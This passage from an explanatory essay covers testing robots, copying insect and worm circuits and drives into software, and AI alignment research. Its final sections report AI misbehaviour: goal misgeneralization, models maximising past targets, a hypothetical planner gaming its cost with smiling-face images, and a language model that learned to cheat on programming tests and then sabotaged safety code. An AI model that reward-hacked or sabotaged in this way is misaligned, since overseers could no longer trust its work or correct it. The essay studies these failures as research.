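Even these numbers assume that the runs are independent. Suppose the 12 runs came from three moths that drove four times each, and every moth either always succeeds or always fails. The 12 successes would then count as only three observations, and the lower limit would be 0.025^(1/3), or about 29 per cent. Real moths are not that consistent, so the right figure for such a test would lie between 29 per cent and the limit for 12 independent runs. The Tokyo researchers avoided most of this problem by using nearly all their moths only once.

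Someone who calls a machine safe because it has never failed a test is relying on two assumptions. One is that failures are rare under the conditions of the test, and the other is that the machine will work under the same conditions. More runs of the same kind support only the first. If a fraction q of future runs takes place under new conditions, where the success rate s is unknown, the overall rate is

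(1 − q) · p + q · s

With q = 0.2 and a perfect success rate under the old conditions, the overall rate could be anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent. More runs under the old conditions would not narrow that range.

For the moth robot, the new condition might be a cold cellar at night. A thousand more daytime runs in a warm tunnel would provide no direct evidence about how it would perform there. Researchers store the moths at 15 degrees to make them less active, and this is more informative because it gives a reason to expect them to search poorly at that temperature.

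Experimenters can also learn more from a small number of runs by spreading them over different conditions. Suppose the robot fails half the time in the cold. Four cold runs would have about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of revealing the problem, while 12 warm runs could not reveal it. Four runs are too few to estimate the failure rate well, but even one failure would show the designer that the rate is not zero.

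### A program that repeats itself exactly

A fixed program produces the same actions every time it gets exactly the same inputs, and the same random numbers if it uses any. An engineer can therefore replay a failure until the cause is clear, and a test of one copy applies to every identical copy. The engineer can't replay a moth's run this way, because by the second attempt the moth is older and may have habituated to the bombykol it smelled during the first.

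But a program that always responds to the same input in the same way can still surprise its owner, who can't know every input in advance. The program that read Kim and colleagues' cultures was the same after twelve hours as after one, but it became less accurate because the cells that supplied its input had changed. A robot without living parts can have the same problem when a sensor gets dirty or the lighting changes.

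Identical copies of a program also share its weaknesses. If an unfamiliar draught causes a search program to fail, ten robots running it in the same place will probably all fail for the same reason. Ten moths might respond differently enough for a few to reach the source, although the designer could not predict which ones.

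## Copying animal circuits and instincts into software

An engineer who wants to reproduce an animal's skill in a program that can be paused and replayed has to decide how much of the animal to copy. An early experiment with a worm's reflex shows that a copy can reproduce a circuit's wiring without the drive that the circuit served.

### A worm's reflex that parks a robot

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. It moves backward or forward when something taps its dish, and biologists know the small circuit behind this reflex. In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) kept the circuit's pattern of connections in a model with 11 neurons and 28 synapses, but used a search program to adjust the strengths of the connections and the properties of the neurons for a new task. The program changed these values slightly at random, ran the circuit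 on the task, and kept the change if the score improved. One version scored each candidate by its worst runs, so that a few lucky runs could not inflate its score.

For the parking task, the circuit's four touch inputs received a start signal, the robot's position (two numbers) and its orientation. The outputs set the robot's speed and turning. The score depended on how close the robot was to a series of checkpoints at set times. The team trained the circuit in simulation and then ran it on a wheeled robot, which they say parked reasonably well, though they give no success rate. In the trained circuit, a neuron that helps command backward movement in the worm commanded right turns.

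The retuned circuit has no tendency to withdraw from a touch. Its objective came entirely from the score used to retune it, so it did not inherit the animal's goal.

The wiring may still have helped. Hasani and colleagues trained ten randomly wired circuits with the same numbers of neurons and synapses as the worm's circuit. On average, the worm's circuit scored 866 at balancing a pendulum, compared with 138 for the random ones, and 2,891 at making a simulated cheetah run, compared with 1,743. But the random circuits had almost no structure, while signals in the worm's circuit pass from sensors through a middle layer to the motor neurons. Random circuits with the same layers would better test whether the worm's particular connections matter. In a separate comparison, a conventional network with as many units balanced the pendulum about as well as the worm's circuit but was much worse at making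 the cheetah run.

### The moth's search without the moth

Other engineers copy an animal's behaviour without copying its neural circuits. The simplest program based on the silkmoth reproduces its surge, zigzag and loop, always at the same speed. *Multisensory-motor integration in olfactory navigation of silkmoth, Bombyx mori* added a rule for speed, based on how living moths moved in virtual reality. *Robust Moth-Inspired Algorithm for Odor Source Localization Using Multimodal Information* (Shigaki, Yamada and colleagues, 2023) adapted this rule for a tracked robot with two alcohol sensors and four wind sensors.

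If the robot smells something while the wind is coming from the front, its forward speed v, in millimetres per second, depends on the number of whiffs per second, f:

v = 129 + 53.6 · f  (f up to 0.7)

v = 246 − 114 · f  (f above 0.7)

The robot therefore speeds up to about 167 millimetres per second at 0.7 whiffs per second and slows to 109 at 1.2. If the wind comes from any other direction, it moves at 105 millimetres per second.

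The team tested the robot indoors with a fan behind the source, indoors with the fan off to one side, and on a windy roof. The robot started about 1.5 metres from a source of ethanol and had three minutes to come within 10 centimetres. Each program made 20 runs in each place. The new program succeeded most often in all three. A program that makes the robot drive upwind whenever it smells something, as flying moths do, succeeded least often. With the fan behind the source, however, that program was the fastest, and the simple constant-speed program was also faster than the new one, so the added caution slowed the robot when the search was easy.

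The programs had ranked in the same order in the earlier study, which ran 1,000 simulated searches for each. The moth-based speed rule had the highest success rate and the upwind program the lowest, so the simulation predicted which program would do best on a roof. All of these tests used open ground and a single source, and Shigaki and colleagues had not yet tried obstacles or several sources.

A male silkmoth would ignore ethanol, so a living moth could not steer a robot to an ethanol leak. Copying the moth's search rules without its receptor let the robot use the same strategy to search for ethanol. But one of the copied rules may be tuned to the female's scent. The earlier study suggests that males slow down above about 0.7 whiffs per second because a female releases her scent in pulses at about 0.8 per second, so more frequent whiffs may mean that she is near. The robot's program keeps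 the 0.7 threshold, though there is no reason to expect an ethanol leak to pulse as a female does. Testing other thresholds would show whether 0.7 suits a leak.

### Running a body from a fly's wiring diagram

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes two simulated fruit fly bodies that each have more than 100 independent joint movements but relatively simple controllers. In 2026, several teams connected such bodies, or simulated robots, to a fly's wiring diagram. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how strongly each synapse acts or how the neurons' activity changes over time. The builder has to assume these or set them by training.

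In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated a fly with a network of 172,433 neurons. They assumed standard published settings for the network and did not train it. One fixed rule turned odours and approaching objects into sensory firing, and another turned the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. It reached 18 per cent when the team shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of connections, and 2 per cent when they replayed its leg commands with its senses off. They concluded that navigation needs the real wiring.

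Muñoz Arias rebuilt the system and found another explanation. The rule that controls the legs slows them on the side where the odour is stronger, which turns the fly towards it. The network influences this through a single number, its *valence*, which measures how far its output favours approach over avoidance. The rebuilt fly reached 22.8 sources on average, fewer than the original, but as in the original, shuffling the wiring reduced the number sharply, to 6.2. Without the odour rule, the intact network reached only 1.9, no better than a random walk. When Muñoz Arias kept the rule but fixed the valence at 1, the intact network reached 23.5 sources, the shuffled one 22.9, and one with its odour-learning centre disabled 24.8.

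In the notation y = d(b(e(x))), the steering was in the decoder d. Shuffling the wiring ruined navigation because it made the valence too small, not because it destroyed a circuit for finding food. The rebuild may differ from the original in ways that matter, because some details missing from the published description had to be chosen and the rebuild missed the accuracy target set in advance. But the test with a fixed valence is still strong evidence that the steering came from the decoder, and anyone who builds such a system could run the same test.

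A decoder that learns can make it even harder to tell what the copied wiring contributes. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a network based on a worm's wiring that controls a simulated fly's body. The network's makers posted it two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. A worm has no circuits for controlling six legs, so walking alone can't show that a fly's brain controls the simulated body.

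Other teams train much more of the system. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* keeps the wiring fixed but trains the parts around it, first to imitate an existing controller and then to earn reward. In the hardest turning test, the body's angle was off by an average of 8.3 degrees with the real wiring, compared with 13.6 with shuffled connections and 13.9 with a conventional network. The real wiring therefore seems to be a good starting point for learning to move a fly's body.

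It is less clear how much of the fly this network preserves. It treats the signalling chemical glutamate as exciting other neurons, whereas Muñoz Arias treats it as inhibiting them, which it often does in a fly's brain. An untrained network with the wrong sign on so many connections would probably behave quite differently, but training can compensate for the mistake.

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026), in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, used a fly's wiring to steer a simulated wheeled robot around obstacles. They also trained the strengths of the connections, by imitating a conventional route planner, and fed distance readings from a laser scanner into neurons that normally sense vibration of the bristles on the fly's head. The robot reached its goal in 96.6 per cent of runs, and in 58.4 per cent when photographic textures replaced the familiar chequerboard. With the photographic textures, a network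 with artificial wiring succeeded in 7.4 per cent of runs, and two standard image-processing networks failed every time.

This is a large advantage under unfamiliar conditions, but it would have been hard to predict how the robot would fail. It succeeded in 73 per cent of runs with the left camera off and 92 per cent with the right camera off. One of the standard networks did worse with the right camera off. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi can't explain this, and they trained each network only once, so another training run might produce a different pattern. When they retrained an earlier fly-based network, it succeeded with unfamiliar textures 29 per cent of the time, against about 42 per cent in the original publication, though the training and tests were not identical.

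Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, tested a network with fly neuron labels on a simulated humanoid robot, which walked successfully in 61 of 63 conditions. One branch of the network was supposed to process depth images, but it always output zero, so changing the images did not affect the robot's actions. The records of how the wiring was extracted and how the network was trained are missing. The robot's success is therefore weak evidence about what a fly's wiring contributes to walking on two legs.

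| Project | Taken from the fly | Added by the builders |
|---|---|---|
| Minnick and colleagues | connections, synapse counts, predicted signs | neuron settings and two fixed rules, no training |
| *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model* | connections and synapse counts | trained input, output, neuron properties and update rule |
| Mahzarnia and Jamshidi | pattern of connections | trained connection strengths and output |
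| Guan and colleagues | neuron labels; source of the wiring undocumented | inputs and outputs for a humanoid; training undocumented |

An exact copy of one fly may not predict how another behaves. Muñoz Arias simulated the wiring of a female and a male fly. An approaching object triggered the take-off signal in the male's network but never in the female's, partly because the map of her visual system is incomplete. Real flies extend the proboscis when their feet touch sugar, but simulated sugar did not trigger this response in either network. A designer who copies a wiring diagram has to test which of the animal's responses the copy reproduces.

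### An insect-inspired policy outside its training conditions

Engineers can also borrow the organisation of an insect's brain without copying its connections. The policy in *Insect-inspired Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control*, from November 2026, has four local controllers and a memory modelled on the fly's odour-learning centre. Each controller proposes an action and a priority, and an arbiter blends the proposals. Reinforcement learning trains all the parts together.

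In the main test, the policy ran a simulated heating and cooling plant with three zones and disturbances it could not observe directly. It held all three zones within 2 degrees of the target for a minute in 29 per cent of new episodes of the kind it had trained on. None of three conventional designs of the same size did so in more than 1 per cent.

The table shows how much smaller its largest temperature errors were than those of two of these designs, one with a memory but no separate modules and one with modules but no memory.

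| Test conditions | Reduction compared with the memory network | Reduction compared with the modular network |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 26% | 46% |
| Stronger heat pulses, weaker cooling, slower sensors | 6% | 26% |
| Several harsher disturbances combined | 9% | 12% |

The 6, 9 and 12 per cent figures could each be due to chance. Under the combined disturbances, every design reached dangerous conditions in every episode.

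Removing any one insect-inspired part raised the accumulated error by 0.5 to 19 per cent. Removing nearly all of them at once, while keeping four separate controllers, raised it by 86 per cent, to a level close to that of the conventional designs. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the parts. One part imitates the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. The plant has no heading, so this part served only as extra memory.

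### Drives proposed for AI systems

In these projects, designers copy an animal's skill and set the objective themselves. Some AI researchers instead want to build in something like an animal's drives and let the system learn the skills.

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton proposed that advanced AI systems should have "maternal instincts". Hinton argued that people can't expect to control systems much smarter than themselves by being stronger, and that the one familiar case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. A mother who cares about her baby would not want to stop caring. Hinton admitted not knowing how to build such instincts into AI.

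A builder would have to specify who counts as the baby, how the system recognises that person's needs, and what it should do when a need conflicts with a wish. Mothers evolved to recognise babies partly by cues such as crying and a baby's face, and cuckoos exploit similar cues in birds. Mothers also overrule their children for the children's own good, which many adults would not accept from a machine. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected the mother-and-baby framing at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. She objects to the relationship itself, so her objection would stand even if someone solved the engineering problem.

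Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, replied that Hinton's idea was a simplified version of a longstanding proposal of his own. LeCun wants systems that can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to built-in guardrails, with submission to humans and empathy at the top. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun describes a system that uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, and picks the actions with the lowest total cost:

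total cost = Σ [IC(s) + TC(s)]

The sum runs over the predicted states s. IC is the *intrinsic cost*, a part that learning can't change and that plays the role of pain, hunger and other basic drives. TC is a part that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Because the system plans afresh each time, it could in principle avoid a harmful action it had never tried.

It is difficult to write IC for something like empathy. A fixed detector of smiling faces would respond to a cue, as the male moth does to bombykol, so a system could lower its cost by showing itself pictures of smiling faces, much as the moth courts scented paper. The problem could be worse than the moth's, because the moth only comes across decoys, while a planner searches for whatever gives the lowest cost. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to inform AI safety, argued in a 2023 critique that LeCun's paper leaves this problem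 unsolved. Making the cost unchangeable preserves bad drives as well as good ones.

Byrnes asks how evolution solved the problem in people. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and starts with no useful knowledge, and a *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains innate drives and supplies rewards. Genes can't label in advance the neurons that will represent "my friend is upset", because that representation forms during life.

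His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sketches a way round this. Crude innate detectors respond to signs of another person, such as a face or a voice, and provide a training signal from which the brain learns to recognise when it is thinking about a person, even an absent one. Thinking about that person's feelings briefly produces an echo of them in one's own body. The steering subsystem can then respond to the combination of thought and echo. For example, if the thought is about a friend and the echo is pleasant, it issues a reward, which motivates one to make the friend happy.

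To build this into an AI system, someone would have to specify the detectors, the reward for each combination of signals, and enough of the system's training for it to learn what people feel. Byrnes offers the account as a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that it produces kindness in a machine. In humans, the same instincts also support spite and status-seeking, and people can avoid feeling sympathy by not thinking of a victim as a person. A designer would want to copy only some of these instincts, but nobody knows whether those would work without the others.

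### Drives with a right amount

Many animal drives are *homeostatic*, which means they keep something near a target level. A thirsty animal drinks until it has had enough, because too much water is harmful too. One simple way to write this is as a penalty for each need:

penalty = (level − target)²

Suppose an agent is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water. Its penalty is the sum of the squared differences from its targets, 9 + 1 = 10. A unit of food would reduce the penalty by 5 and a unit of water by only 1, so the agent should eat first. After two units of food, it is equally short of both. Eating 5 units would leave it 2 units over its target, with a penalty of 4 for food. An agent that earned a point for every unit of food or water would have no reason to stop eating, or to drink at all if food were easier to get.

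In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models tasks of this kind in plain text. The models had to keep one or more quantities near a target, harvest a resource without exhausting it, or balance several goals with diminishing returns. They often did well at first, and in some runs they succeeded to the end. In others, they chose sensibly for a while, then began to push a quantity far past its target or to pursue one goal and neglect the rest, and they usually did not recover. The problem was most noticeable with several goals.

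The models evidently understood the instructions, since they had been following them. Pihlakas and colleagues interpret the failures as an underlying bias towards maximising a single goal without limit. The models may instead be copying their own recent actions, so that a few increases in a row lead to more. Varying the action history shown to a model while keeping the current levels the same could separate these explanations. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the failure rates probably don't apply to current ones. The results still show, as the Brelands' pigs did, that a short test can miss failures that appear later.

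An agent with a target also needs a good cue. If its goal is to keep a sensor reading at the target, it will register success even when the sensor is broken and always shows the target value.

### A coin at the end of the level

A designer can instead train a system on examples of success and hope that it learns the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed that this can fail even when the reward is correct. They trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it, the character often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

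*Goal misgeneralization* is this combination of a skill that carries over to new conditions and a goal that does not. The ambiguity is the same as with bombykol and the female moth. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not favor learning one over the other.

Suppose the two policies earn different rewards on a fraction ε of the training levels, and that the intended one earns Δ more on those. Its average advantage is

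ε · Δ

If the coin is always at the end, ε and the advantage are both 0, however long the training lasts. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in even a few per cent of the levels made the failure much rarer. This is encouraging, but the designer has to know which two goals to separate. In another of their games, the program was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. After training with few keys and many chests, it was given many keys and few chests, and it kept collecting keys it could not use.

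In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found a similar problem in a language model. They showed it examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknown letters before working out a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknown letters, it often asked a needless but harmless question anyway, such as what the value of 6 was. None of the examples had shown that it should sometimes ask nothing.

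### The argument from evolution

Some researchers see evolution as a much larger example of the same failure. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people do not generally try to leave as many as possible. They want things that once led to more descendants, such as sex, sweet food and affection, and they use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses evolution to illustrate how a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that pursues another. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on the comparison, and expect training to give powerful AI systems strange goals that their makers did not choose.

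Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is a poor comparison for training neural networks. Evolution selects genes, which set up a brain's learning process and rewards, but it does not adjust the connections a person forms while learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome holds about one bit for every 16,000 connections. Gradient training, the usual method for neural networks, instead calculates how each connection strength affects the error and adjusts them all directly.

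Pope also argues that a modern person who loves ice cream is not like the CoinRun program on a new level, because that person learned the taste in the present environment, by eating ice cream and finding it rewarding. A closer comparison would be two programs trained on different data.

This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from human desires, but it is weaker against the male silkmoth, which will try to mate with scented paper without first having a rewarding experience with it. Selection shaped that response fairly directly, so the moth shows that selecting for an outcome can produce a policy tied to a cue. However, a moth can't think about what its designer wanted, and its behaviour doesn't show how often gradient training will produce such a policy.

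Designers using gradient training can choose the examples, add decoys, examine the network and train it again, none of which evolution could do. But the CoinRun results show that precise adjustment doesn't help when two goals earn the same reward on every example. These experiments are better evidence than the history of human desires that a network can learn the wrong goal, because they involve the training method in dispute. They are weak evidence that a powerful system would end up with a goal that people could not correct, since small programs in simple games have no means of resisting correction.

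Later work with a large language model partly supports both sides. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, such as sabotaging the code for a safety project. This other misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, although it still cheated. The same rewarded action therefore led to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on what the model had been told about it. Nobody could have used instructions to influence a silkmoth's evolution, but the researchers still had to find out by experiment which instruction would work.
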